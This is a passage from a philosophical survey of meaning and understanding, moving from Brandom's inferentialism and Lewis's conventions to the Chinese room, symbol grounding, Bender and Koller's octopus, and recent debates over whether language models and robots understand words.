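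Describing how a word is used includes saying how people should respond to it. An assistant who brings a beam when the builder calls "Slab!" has made a mistake, and the builder can send him back. A rule such as "On hearing 'Slab!', bring a slab" can't fully explain what makes this a mistake, because people can also apply the rule correctly or incorrectly. If applying a rule correctly always required another rule, that rule would require one too, and nobody could ever get started. In *From German Idealism to American Pragmatism—and Back*, Brandom (2014) draws this regress from Wittgenstein and finds it earlier in Kant. He concludes that some norms exist in how people treat one another's actions as right or wrong, before anyone puts those norms into words.

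A robot that fetched stones on command could do the assistant's job, but that job involves only part of what speakers do with language. As Brandom reports, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished moves into language, within it and out of it. Ruth makes an entry move if she sees a mug on the shelf and says "The mug is on the shelf". She makes a move within language if she concludes from this that the shelf is not empty. She makes an exit move if she decides "I shall get the mug down" and reaches for it. The builders go straight from a call to a fetched stone, with no move within language. Neither can tell the other that there are no slabs left, or ask why he wants one. For Brandom, words have conceptual content only within a practice of giving and asking for reasons, so the builders' signals are not yet a language in his sense.

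### Keeping score

Brandom worked out this view in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He calls it inferentialism, because it explains a sentence's meaning by its role in reasoning. Someone who asserts something takes on a commitment and may have to show that they are entitled to it. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), Brandom says that understanding an utterance is knowing what the speaker has committed themselves to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it.

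In Ruth and Sam's kitchen, someone who says "The mug is on the shelf" is also committed to "The shelf is not empty". The speaker has good reason to say "The mug is clean", since the household washes mugs before putting them away, but is not committed to it, because someone may have been careless. The speaker has also ruled out "The mug is in the dishwasher", meaning that nobody committed to one of these claims can be entitled to the other. The speaker would be entitled to say that the mug is on the shelf if they had just seen it there.

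Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score for all the others. When Ruth asserts something, Sam updates her score as follows:

1. He adds to her commitments the claim itself and everything that he thinks it commits her to.
2. He adds to her entitlements everything that he thinks it gives her good reason to say.
3. He removes from her entitlements every claim that is incompatible with something she is committed to.

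He also treats her as entitled to the claim by default, and as having licensed other people to repeat it. A short exchange then runs like this:

| Move | Sam's score for Ruth | Ruth's score for Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: "The mug is on the shelf." | Committed and entitled: mug on shelf, shelf not empty. Entitled only: mug clean. | Entitled only, on Ruth's word: mug on shelf. |
| Sam: "It's in the dishwasher. I put it there after breakfast." | Committed but not entitled until she gives a reason: mug on shelf, shelf not empty. | Committed and entitled: mug in dishwasher, put there after breakfast. No longer entitled: mug on shelf. |
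| Ruth: "I emptied the dishwasher ten minutes ago." | Committed and entitled: dishwasher emptied, mug on shelf, shelf not empty. Entitled only: mug clean. | Committed and entitled: put there after breakfast. Committed but not entitled: mug in dishwasher. |
| Sam: "Oh, so it's on the shelf." | No change. | Committed and entitled: mug on shelf, put in dishwasher after breakfast. Withdrawn: mug in dishwasher. |

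Sam's objection counts as a challenge because he is entitled, at first sight, to a claim that conflicts with Ruth's. She answers it with a reason, which works because mugs in this house go from the dishwasher to the shelf. If she had had no answer, she would have lost the authority she claimed by speaking. If a visitor later asks Sam where the mug is, he can say it's on the shelf without having looked, and if the visitor doubts it, he can refer her to Ruth.

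Two people may keep different scores for the same speaker because each uses the inferences they accept. If Sam painted the shelf an hour ago, he will count Ruth as committed to the claim that a mug is on wet paint, whether or not she knows about the paint.

People can also end up committed to incompatible claims through no fault of their own. Brandom describes a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that a sample contains *E. coli*, which does not hold a certain purple stain, and then sees the sample turn purple. She is now entitled to neither conclusion, and she can't work out from the meanings of her words whether to doubt the symptoms or the stain. A robot that had accepted Ruth's claim and then found an empty shelf in its camera image would likewise have to choose between doubting her and doubting its camera.

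### Labelling and describing

Suppose someone hands you a wand and tells you that its light comes on only when you point it at something "grivey". You find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, but dogs and window shades aren't. Before long you can apply the word without error. Brandom, who made up the example, says you still wouldn't know what you had learned about a doorknob by learning that it was grivey, because nothing follows from being grivey.

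He calls this labelling and contrasts it with describing, which is classification with consequences. If the boxes in an attic have red, yellow and green stickers, you can tell only that the boxes with red stickers have something in common. Once the owner explains that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "look through", the stickers describe the boxes.

A parrot trained to squawk "That's red!" at red things is in the same position as the person with the wand. It responds reliably, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they can't be green all over. People can still learn from it that something red is nearby, just as they can learn from a motion detector that someone is at the door. When a person says "The traffic light is red", the hearer can also use that claim as a premise and ask the person to defend it.

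If Brandom is right, word-world grounding alone is not understanding. A robot with a perfect mug detector would have connected "mug" to mugs, but it would still only be labelling them. It would also need to grasp that a mug holds liquid, that it isn't a plate and that it may break if dropped. Brandom holds that words such as "red" need both a reliable response to red things and a place in reasoning, and that philosophers have repeatedly made the mistake of treating one of these as sufficient.

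Brandom draws the line for understanding between sentience, the kind of awareness that people share with many animals that have no language, and sapience, the ability to use concepts. On this view, a robot would not have to feel the warmth of a mug to understand the word "mug". He says that extraterrestrials or digital computers would count as sapient if their practices had the right structure, "however unlike us they may be in other respects". Those who think understanding depends on a living body would reject this.

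It is harder to say when a machine's trained responses amount to reasoning. A trainer could teach the parrot to follow "That's red!" with "That's coloured!", but this would only give it a second trained response, and adding more doesn't obviously produce reasoning. Brandom answers that a real report is a commitment, which the speaker is responsible for and others can challenge. The difference between the parrot and a person therefore depends partly on their relations to other speakers, and an engineer couldn't find it just by counting the connections inside the machine. Philosophers have since used similar arguments about norms to question whether language models can assert anything.

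### Does starting from use lead to inference?

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that a semantic theory must be judged against how language is used, but denies that this favours inference over truth. His example is Davidson, who put use first and kept truth conditions. Davidson held that a truth-conditional theory should be tested by how well it makes sense of speakers as rational agents.

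Brandom suggested that inference is closer to practice because inferring is something people do. MacFarlane answers that people also assert things, and that truth is, in some sense, a standard for correct assertion. He adds that Brandom's score doesn't record anyone's inferences. Suppose somebody challenges Tom's claim that an apple is ripe, and Tom replies that it's a Winesap and it's red. Tom regains his entitlement to the claim even if he never inferred it from those facts.

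A philosopher could make the stronger demand that the basic notions of semantics be defined entirely in terms of what people may or must do. Truth-conditional theories don't meet this demand, and MacFarlane doubts that Brandom's does either. A commitment to pay taxes is an obligation to do something, but a commitment to the claim that the mug is on the shelf can't be an obligation to assert everything that follows from it, because the asserting would never end. MacFarlane compares such a commitment to a strike in baseball, which affects what players must do but is not itself an obligation. Scorekeepers could play Brandom's game without the words "commitment" and "entitlement" by writing each player's sentences in the red and yellow columns of a notebook and sanctioning anyone who had a sentence in the red column that was missing from the yellow one.

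The best reply, which MacFarlane gives on Brandom's behalf, is that keeping score is also something people do. Saying that one claim commits a speaker to another means that anyone who records the first for her ought to record the second as well. Recording a commitment, in turn, means taking oneself to be allowed to sanction her unless she is entitled to the claim. But this explanation still relies on entitlement, and MacFarlane leaves open whether anyone can explain entitlement in terms of permitted and required actions alone. If nobody can, someone who starts from use has no compelling reason to give up truth conditions. A programmer could easily give a robot a red and a yellow column for keeping score, but it is much less clear whether other people could sanction the robot for what it had written there.

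### Building phrases out of inferences

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that the meaning of a phrase can't be its inferential role. People understand "brown cow" the first time they hear it, so its meaning comes from the meanings of the two words. But someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will infer "That is dangerous" from "That is a brown cow", but not from "That is brown" or from "That is a cow". The inferential role of "brown cow" therefore seems to include something that doesn't come from either word.

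One response is to count only the inferences that belong to the meaning, such as the one from "cow" to "animal", and leave out opinions about danger. That requires a line between what follows from the meanings of words and what follows from facts about the world. W. V. Quine argued that there is no such line, and Brandom does not rely on one. He says, for instance, that anyone who believes all the yachts in the harbour are sloops will treat "It's a yacht in the harbour" as committing a speaker to "It's a sloop".

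He can also respond that inferences can have several premises. Brandom notes that it is appropriate to call something ripe if it is red and a raspberry, though neither fact is enough alone. Similarly, for the woman who fears brown cows, part of the role of "brown" is that it implies "dangerous" when combined with "cow". The role of "brown cow" then does come from the roles of its words. He also points out that Frege's logic gives rules for computing the inferential roles of complex concepts from those of simpler ones.

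The drawback is that the meaning of "brown" now depends partly on her opinions about cows, so she means something slightly different by it than someone who likes them. Fodor and Lepore think this would make it a mystery how people ever understand each other. Brandom replies that speakers don't need identical inferential roles, only the ability to keep track of the differences, as Sam does when he scores Ruth's remark in light of his wet paint. People sometimes do this, but it's unclear whether they could do it for every word at once. A truth-conditional theory avoids the difficulty because it gives "brown" the same entry for everybody.

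### Clauses that nobody asserts

Ruth says, "If the mug is on the shelf, Sam emptied the dishwasher." She has not asserted that the mug is on the shelf, so she is not committed to any claim about where it is. But if she then finds it there, she can conclude that Sam emptied the dishwasher. This conclusion follows only if "the mug is on the shelf" means the same inside the conditional as when she says it on its own.

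Any theory that identifies the meaning of a sentence with the act people perform by uttering it faces the Frege-Geach problem, which is that people can use the sentence inside a longer one without performing that act. Peter Geach, who took the point from Frege, used it in 1960 against philosophers who said that to call something good is to commend it and not to describe it. He compared their view to the claim that "She is happy" doesn't describe anyone and merely "macarizes" her, which is an archaic way of saying that it calls her happy. One objection to that claim is that a person who says "If she is happy, John should be glad" hasn't macarized anyone, although "happy" clearly contributes something to the sentence. Griceans face the problem too, since someone who says "if the mug is on the shelf" doesn't intend anyone to believe that it is.

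Brandom replies that a sentence keeps its inferential role inside a conditional, even though the speaker isn't asserting it there. By asserting the conditional, Ruth endorses the inference from "The mug is on the shelf" to "Sam emptied the dishwasher". Once she is committed to the first sentence, a commitment to the second is added to her score. Brandom also uses conditionals to separate what a sentence says from what people do in saying it. "The mug is on the shelf" and "I believe that the mug is on the shelf" are appropriate in much the same circumstances, so a theory based only on those circumstances would give them the same meaning. But "If the mug is on the shelf, then the mug is on the shelf" can't be false, while asserting "If I believe that the mug is on the shelf, then it is on the shelf" takes some confidence in my own beliefs.

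This reply works fairly well, because an inferential role is not an act. Robots face the same problem in practice. A robot that treated every clause as a report would throw away an intact mug when told, "If the mug is chipped, throw it away."

### Lewis gives both sides a part

David Lewis's "Languages and Language" (1975) distinguishes a language from language. A language is a function that assigns truth conditions to sentences, and formal semanticists study such functions. In one of them, L₁, "The mug is on the shelf" is true if and only if the mug is on the shelf. In another, L₂, the same sentence is true if and only if the mug is in the sink. Neither function is mathematically better. Language, by contrast, is something people do, and what they do makes L₁, rather than L₂, the language of Ruth and Sam's kitchen.

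Lewis held that a population uses a language by having a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) reproduces his definition of being truthful in L₁, which is to try never to utter any sentence that is not true in L₁. In *Meaning Without Use*, Lewis later described being trusting as expecting others to be truthful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a convention because everyone is truthful and trusting, everyone believes that the others are, and this belief gives each of them a reason to carry on. Ruth says "The mug is on the shelf" only when she thinks it is, because she wants Sam to find the mug and expects him to look on the shelf. Sam looks there because he expects her to be truthful in L₁. If everyone around them changed to L₂, they would both have a reason to change too. Lewis had earlier used signalling games, which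 are simple mathematical models, to show how such a convention might work without any prior agreement.

Brandom demands this kind of explanation from semanticists, and he credits Lewis with answering the challenge directly. The convention also explains why the entry λx. mug(x) picks out mugs, which the entry alone does not explain.

Several details remain in dispute. A convention must have alternatives, and *Lewis on conventions and meaning* (Speaks, 2008) discusses Tyler Burge's objection that people can speak a language without knowing that there could be any other. Schiffer raised a problem about sentences that nobody uses. Almost all the sentences of English are more than a million words long, so no habit of truthfulness covers them, and countless functions match L₁ on every sentence people actually say but differ on the rest. Lewis answered that use fixes the meanings of ordinary sentences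 and that a grammar without arbitrary twists extends them to the others. His answer relies on grammar, but *i before e lewis language and languages* (2012) points out that in 1975 he had seen no promising way to say that a population used one grammar rather than another that generated the same language. A convention about whole sentences thus leaves open how speakers put the sentences together, which is the question formal semanticists set out to answer.

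Lewis's account resolves much of Strawson's Homeric struggle, because semanticists can go on deriving truth conditions from words and structure while their opponents explain why a community has one set of truth conditions and not another. There is still disagreement about which facts connect a community with its language. Lewis describes those facts in terms of what people believe and expect, so his speakers must be able to think about mugs before they share a word for them. Jackman argues that this conflicts with work by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and Burge, which suggests that what people think depends partly on the language they share. A man who can't tell porcelain from stoneware can still wonder whether his mug is porcelain, because other speakers know the difference. Brandom avoids the conflict by starting from commitments that people hold one another to and explaining belief in terms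 of those.

Suppose two robots say "The mug is on the shelf" only when their cameras show it there, and drive to the shelf whenever they hear the sentence. Their outward behavior would show the same regularity as Ruth and Sam's. On Lewis's account, whether they were using L₁ would depend on whether they had beliefs and expectations. On Brandom's, it would depend on whether they could challenge each other's claims and answer for their own.

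## Thought experiments about machines that handle words

In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people will say no if asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer because they had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that the programs understood nothing.

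### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, and the rule book tells him which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call what he passes back answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well. They can't tell from his answers that he understands only the English stories.

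Searle directed this at "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program really does understand. The argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lays it out, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
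3. So strong AI is false.

Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than people often suppose, is that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, because a program deals with the shapes of symbols and those don't determine what the symbols are about. He thought that machines can think, since brains are machines and brains think. He also allowed that Martians made of different stuff might understand things, and that people might one day build an artefact that does. He compared this to asking whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.

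Most critics accept that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. The systems reply holds that he is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk around outdoors. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

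The philosopher David Cole thinks Searle looks for the understanding in the wrong place. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't give Searle's height or describe his breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone whose memories and opinions come from the program, and we can't tell whether that someone understands them from the fact that Searle doesn't. Searle replied to such suggestions that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. This reply works against anyone who wants to prove that the room understands. But Searle wanted to prove that it doesn't, and he can't do that just by saying that he doesn't understand Chinese.

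### A room with cameras and arms

Another group of critics agreed with Searle about the room but thought that a robot would be different. They said that a computer would understand what it was told if it had a television camera, arms and legs, and could move around, hammer nails, and eat and drink. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, and they thought a robot could learn the same way.

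Searle pointed out that supporters of this robot reply concede that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then changed the story so that some of the characters that reach him in the room come from the robot's camera, and some that he sends out drive its motors, but nobody has told him so. When a mug comes into view, he receives a squiggle, looks it up and sends back another, and outside the arm reaches for the mug. He doesn't know that there is a mug or an arm. Searle concluded that the robot has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

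The weak point in Searle's answer is that the robot reply attributes understanding to the robot, not to the man inside it. To rule that out, Searle has to imagine himself containing the whole system, as he did against the systems reply, and this works less well here. He can carry out a program in his head, but a camera turns light into signals, and he can't do that by following rules about symbols. If he leaves the camera out, he doesn't contain the whole system. If he does the camera's job with his own eyes, he will see the mug and may soon work out which squiggle goes with it. Searle could say that he would then be using a human ability that the robot lacks, but whether the robot lacks it is the question in dispute.

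Searle also agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing about how it worked. He thought we should give up that belief once we learned that a program explained everything the robot did. But a neuroscientist might someday explain everything a person does by describing how neurons affect one another, and nobody would conclude that the person had no mind. Searle treated the two cases differently because he thought neurons have the causal powers that produce understanding and programs don't. He never identified those powers, so an engineer who accepted his argument would not know what to build.

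### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a common response to Searle, that symbols get their meaning when something connects them to the world "in the right way". The psychologist Stevan Harnad thought this phrase hid most of the difficulty. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more characters, so you never learn what any of them means.

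Learning Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, but perhaps not hopeless. People have deciphered ancient scripts in similar conditions by relying on their own language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone would be impossible, and that a computer that only handles symbols is in the same position. He thinks people supply the meanings themselves when they read such a computer's output, as they do when they read a printed book. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of explaining how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself.

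Harnad's remedy is to build words up from perception in three stages:

- An iconic representation is an internal copy of the pattern that something casts on the senses. By comparing such copies, a system can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they look.
- A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from things one might confuse with them, such as mules. The copies can't do this alone, because they shade into one another. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features from experience.
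- A symbolic representation combines the names of such categories into descriptions of the form "An X is a Y that is Z".

A robot that had learned to recognise mugs and lids could be told that a stein is a mug with a lid, and could then recognise the first stein it saw. Once it had learned a small number of words by looking, it could use the rest of the dictionary.

Harnad denies that the earlier stages give a system meaning on their own. He thinks an internal copy of a horse no more means a horse than a photograph in a camera does, and he calls a list of named categories "an inert taxonomy". Brandom similarly holds that a parrot that squawks "That's red!" is only labelling. Unlike Brandom, Harnad thinks the missing element is rules for combining the names, and he does not mention other speakers.

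Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that linking a word to a stored sensory image is not enough, and Harnad's scheme is one of their targets. Harnad says that the connection between the image and the horse is simply causal, since horses produce the patterns. But a causal connection alone doesn't explain how a robot could make a mistake. Suppose the robot's mug detector also responds to a candle in the shape of a mug. If the detector's state means whatever sets it off, then it means "mug or mug-shaped candle", and the robot is never wrong. To say that the robot mistook a candle for a mug, we need something that makes mugs the correct cause and candles an incorrect one.

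### The octopus and the bear

Thirty years after Harnad's paper, programs were learning from far more text than any dictionary contains. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about them. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it becomes extremely good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other.

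For a while, the octopus's chat passes for a person's. Then a bear attacks the islander, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could not give a useful answer, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has never come across this request. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. The octopus receives only the expressions, and they thought it could not recover the intentions from those, however skilled it was.

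Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, reply that the octopus fails because it has heard so little. If it had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and followed the world's web traffic for twenty years, they argue, it could probably say something sensible about sticks and bears. They were right, since language models now answer such questions well. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. Their version separates two claims that the original did not distinguish. The first is that a learner with only text will eventually make mistakes that expose it. This can be tested, and it has not held up for questions of this sort. The second is that the learner's messages would mean nothing even if it were never exposed, which no test of its answers could settle.

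Sahlgren and Carlsson also deny that understanding is one thing that a system either has or lacks. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box walks towards a closed door, looks at you and calls out "Door!" Understanding this could mean being able to use the word correctly in sentences, knowing which object it refers to, grasping that the person wants help, or being able to open the door. Someone who answers "Yes, it is" understands the word but has missed the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that a language model can use words correctly in relation to other words, and that this is a real kind of understanding. They add that if recognising intentions were the test, a scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables would understand language better than a model that does almost as well as people at reading comprehension, because the chatbot sorts what people say into a list of intentions.

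The chatbot example is less damaging to Bender and Koller's argument than it looks, since they could deny that picking an item from a fixed list is recognising an intention. Separating the kinds of understanding doesn't help a robot much, because it needs all of them at once to respond to a request for a mug. Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that no language model can carry out an instruction by itself. The octopus could tell the islander what to do about a bear without being able to recognise one.

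### Three kinds of connection

The philosopher Holger Lyre (2024) distinguishes three kinds of connection that might give a system's words their meaning. Causal grounding links a word to the things it is about. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community that uses the word. Functional grounding comes from the role a word or internal state plays within the system, including its links to other words. Lyre thinks each kind comes in degrees, and that language models have a little of all three and so understand language in an elementary way.

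Harnad requires causal grounding and some functional grounding, since names must also combine into sentences. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus lacks causal grounding and, above all, social grounding, because it has no access to what the islanders are trying to do with their words. Sahlgren and Carlsson argue that functional grounding is enough for one kind of understanding. Searle, unlike the others, denies that there is any understanding even when all three kinds of grounding are present. In his example, the man in the robot has causal links to mugs, his symbols play the right part in the robot's workings, and the people outside talk to the robot as they would to anyone.

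### Meaning without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that causal grounding is the kind that matters, but that a program can have it without ever sensing anything. In the version of their paper that they published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something:

- the state carries information about that thing, because there is a suitable chain of causes between them;
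- a process of selection, such as evolution or training, has given the state the function of carrying this information.

Under the second condition, if training preserved the robot's detector because it helped the robot find mugs, then the detector's function is to detect mugs, and it makes an error when a candle sets it off.

A language model meets the first condition indirectly, by learning from what people who handle mugs write about them. Similarly, most people have only heard or read about enriched uranium, but they can still think about it. People born blind also learn a good deal about colours from what others say and write. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model still differs substantially from a person, because it depends entirely on other people's contact with the world, whereas a person has plenty of their own.

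The second condition is harder to meet for a program that has only learned to predict the next word, because its success depends on the text and not directly on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that companies give to chatbots. People rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and the training changes the model so that it produces answers they would rank higher. Whether "A mug holds more than an espresso cup" is true depends on mugs and cups. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model say true things about mugs, it has the function of carrying information about mugs. They suggest more cautiously that prediction alone is sometimes enough, since a model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the pieces on the board.

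They accept that the patterns in a model's words often match patterns in the world, but they do not rely on this. They report an experiment in which researchers gave the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes that computers use for a few colours, and it then produced good codes for other colour words. A learner with only text can therefore work out more than Harnad's dictionary suggests. But it is easy to find a match between almost any two sets of things, so a match alone doesn't make the model's words refer to colours.

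To show that senses are not enough, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A neural network then learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of somebody's experience. It would connect "mug" to how mugs look, what they weigh and how a hand closes around one. But like a language model, it would have learned from other people's dealings with mugs and had none of its own. They argue that rich recordings alone don't ensure that the network's states are about mugs.

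A real body may not help either. SayCan, a Google robot, has a language model that breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and separate software moves the robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot fetched the apple, so the robot's body makes no difference to what the model's words are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with a program that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The program looked at an unfamiliar object and received the text "This is a dax". It then had to pick up a dax when told to, and it learned from whether it succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the program's word "dax" is about those virtual objects.

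On this account, a name's connection to a thing depends on whether success in dealing with that thing has shaped the states that go with the name. They say in their post that recent vision-language-action models, the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, may differ from SayCan. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot bring about the right result. Whether this connects the robot's words to things depends on whether the words affect what it does, and some of these models move in much the same way whatever the instruction is.

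One objection to the argument from chatbots is that people can only reward answers that seem true to them. If most of the people who rank answers believe a myth about microwaving mugs, training favours states that help the model repeat it. One could then say that the function of these states is to please those people, and that truth matters only when they can recognise it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a state whose function is to get things right can still often get them wrong, just as an animal built to detect predators can raise many false alarms. This shows that errors are compatible with their view, but not which of the two functions training produces.

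In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from an ordinary controller, such as a thermostat, whose states people also tune to produce the right result. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the thermostat's states represent temperature, since they don't think representing something requires understanding it. Some neurons in a mammal's brain represent edges without understanding anything. But this reply makes their conclusion more modest than it sounds, because a language model's words could be about mugs in a sense in which a thermostat's states are about heat. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that the connection to things in the world is what matters, but thinks they haven't solved the problem.

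### Borrowing other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models go around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways in which a person can get an answer to a question. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or type a prompt into a language model and interpret what comes out. Let h be the person's situation, meaning what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from the texts, and P_AI(h) is the set of claims that the user finds in the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

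P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that it makes no claim that the texts wouldn't support. A claim outside P_human(h) is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

People in different situations can type the same words. Suppose Ruth has a plain porcelain mug and Sam has one with a gold rim, and both type "Can I put my mug in the dishwasher?" The texts support "Yes, porcelain is fine" for Ruth, "No, the gold will wear off" for Sam, and "Look for a symbol on the base" for both. The model receives the same words from both, so the only answer that is safe for both is to look for the symbol, whereas a robot in the kitchen could look at the mug.

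In this framework people also have a direct link to the world, which Floridi and his co-authors call experience. The language model has no such link. It works with sentences that people have already connected to mugs and gold rims, and other people then interpret its output. Floridi and colleagues conclude that its apparent grasp of meaning derives entirely from human experience and practices, and that nobody should credit it with understanding. In Lyre's terms, they require a system to have its own causal grounding and a place in the social practices that govern how words are used.

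Floridi and his co-authors agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about most of the facts. Both groups think a language model's connection to mugs comes through people. They disagree about whether a borrowed connection is still a connection, as most people's connection to uranium is, or only a way to use other people's. The mathematics doesn't settle the disagreement, because Floridi and his co-authors define the last step, from output to claims, as something the user does. A robot with a camera doesn't fit neatly into either of their two routes, since it has some contact with the mug but learned the word from people.

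### Doing without reference

Reto Gubelmann thinks that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. According to the summary of his argument in *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak 2025), the problem depends on the semantic assumption that an utterance is meaningful because of its relation to things outside language. Gubelmann replaces this with a pragmatics-first view, which bases meaning on the norms of a community of speakers. Those norms leave traces in what people write, and a language model can in principle learn them from its training data. If it does, there is no further gap between its words and the world.

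In Lyre's terms, Gubelmann demands only social grounding. But a system can behave in line with a norm without being bound by it. A thermostat behaves in line with the rule "Turn on the heating when it is cold", but it doesn't follow the rule. Someone who starts from norms, as Brandom does, will want to know whether other speakers can challenge a language model and hold it to its answers. Text also records some of the norms for "mug" only at second hand. The right response to a request for a mug is to hand one over, and a program can read many descriptions of this without ever having done it or been corrected for bringing a bowl. A robot that lives with people could take part in those corrections, so Gubelmann's view may suit it better than it suits a chatbot.

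Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025) take the opposite view, that the outputs of language models are meaningless. People learn things from these outputs every day, but a person can learn from something that has no meaning in the relevant sense, as Grice's example of measles spots shows. The outputs are also in English, and an English sentence has a meaning as a type, whoever or whatever produces it. If wind and rain happened to wear "The mug is on the shelf" into a rock, a reader could say what that sentence means in English, but nobody would have told them where the mug was. So the claim is most plausible if it concerns what a particular output means when a machine produces it. The claim would be more serious for a robot, because someone who asks it where the mug is wants the robot to tell them.

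### Whether understanding has to feel like something

Searle's original 1980 argument was about understanding and intentionality, the property of being about something. In 2010 he extended the conclusion to consciousness, saying that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this extension, but the extension fits the way Searle tells the story. He knows that he doesn't understand Chinese because he can compare what it is like to read English with what it is like to read squiggles. Harnad also links understanding to conscious experience. By 2012 he was arguing that the core problem Searle had exposed was about feeling, and that feeling requires sensory connections to the world.

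This adds a requirement that none of Lyre's three kinds of grounding meets. A robot might recognise mugs, talk about them, answer for what it said and learn from its mistakes, but on this view it would still not understand "mug" unless it had a conscious experience of understanding the word. No experiment on its use of words could show that it understood, since a robot without conscious experience could in principle do equally well.

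People who reject the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program might understand a sentence without being conscious, and that a robot might have the experiences and desires of a dog without understanding language. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave consciousness out because they ask only whether internal states are about anything. Brandom's account of understanding also leaves it out. Anyone who accepts the link should expect research on robots and language to leave their main question open.

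### How far to trust the stories

In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. None of them knew Portuguese, and the hero concludes that simulating thought is not thinking. Like Searle, he finds no understanding in any part of the system and infers that the whole has none.

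Cole challenges the intuition behind the stadium and the room by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and knows exactly what it is doing as it passes signals to its neighbours. These neurons would find it quite implausible that together they understood English, but they would be wrong, because Cole does understand English. The intuition therefore gives the wrong result in the one case where we know the answer. This doesn't prove that the room understands Chinese. A defender of Searle can reply that neurons have powers that students with pencils lack, but then the argument rests on a theory about neurons rather than on the story.

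A thought experiment can refute the claim that something is always enough for understanding by describing one possible case in which it isn't. The case must actually be possible, and people must judge it correctly. Few of Searle's critics doubt that a man could in principle follow the rules, but they doubt Searle's judgement that nothing in the room understands. The dictionary example depends much less on judgements about understanding. It raises the question of what connects symbols to things, which anyone who thinks a machine's words have meaning needs to answer.

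Coelho Mollo and Millière designed their recording implants to weaken the intuition behind the octopus thought experiment, but they rely on another intuition, that a network trained on recordings has had no contact with the world. They admit that recordings still seem closer to the world than text does. They treat this as a difference in how much information each contains, but someone sympathetic to Harnad could take it as a sign that the senses matter.

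Searle's room and the retold octopus also assume that the machine answers perfectly, so its behaviour gives the two sides nothing to examine. Real robots make mistakes, and those mistakes are evidence about what their words are connected to. For example, a robot might bring a bowl when asked for a mug, or fetch the same mug whatever anyone says.

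## Mathematical models of speakers and listeners

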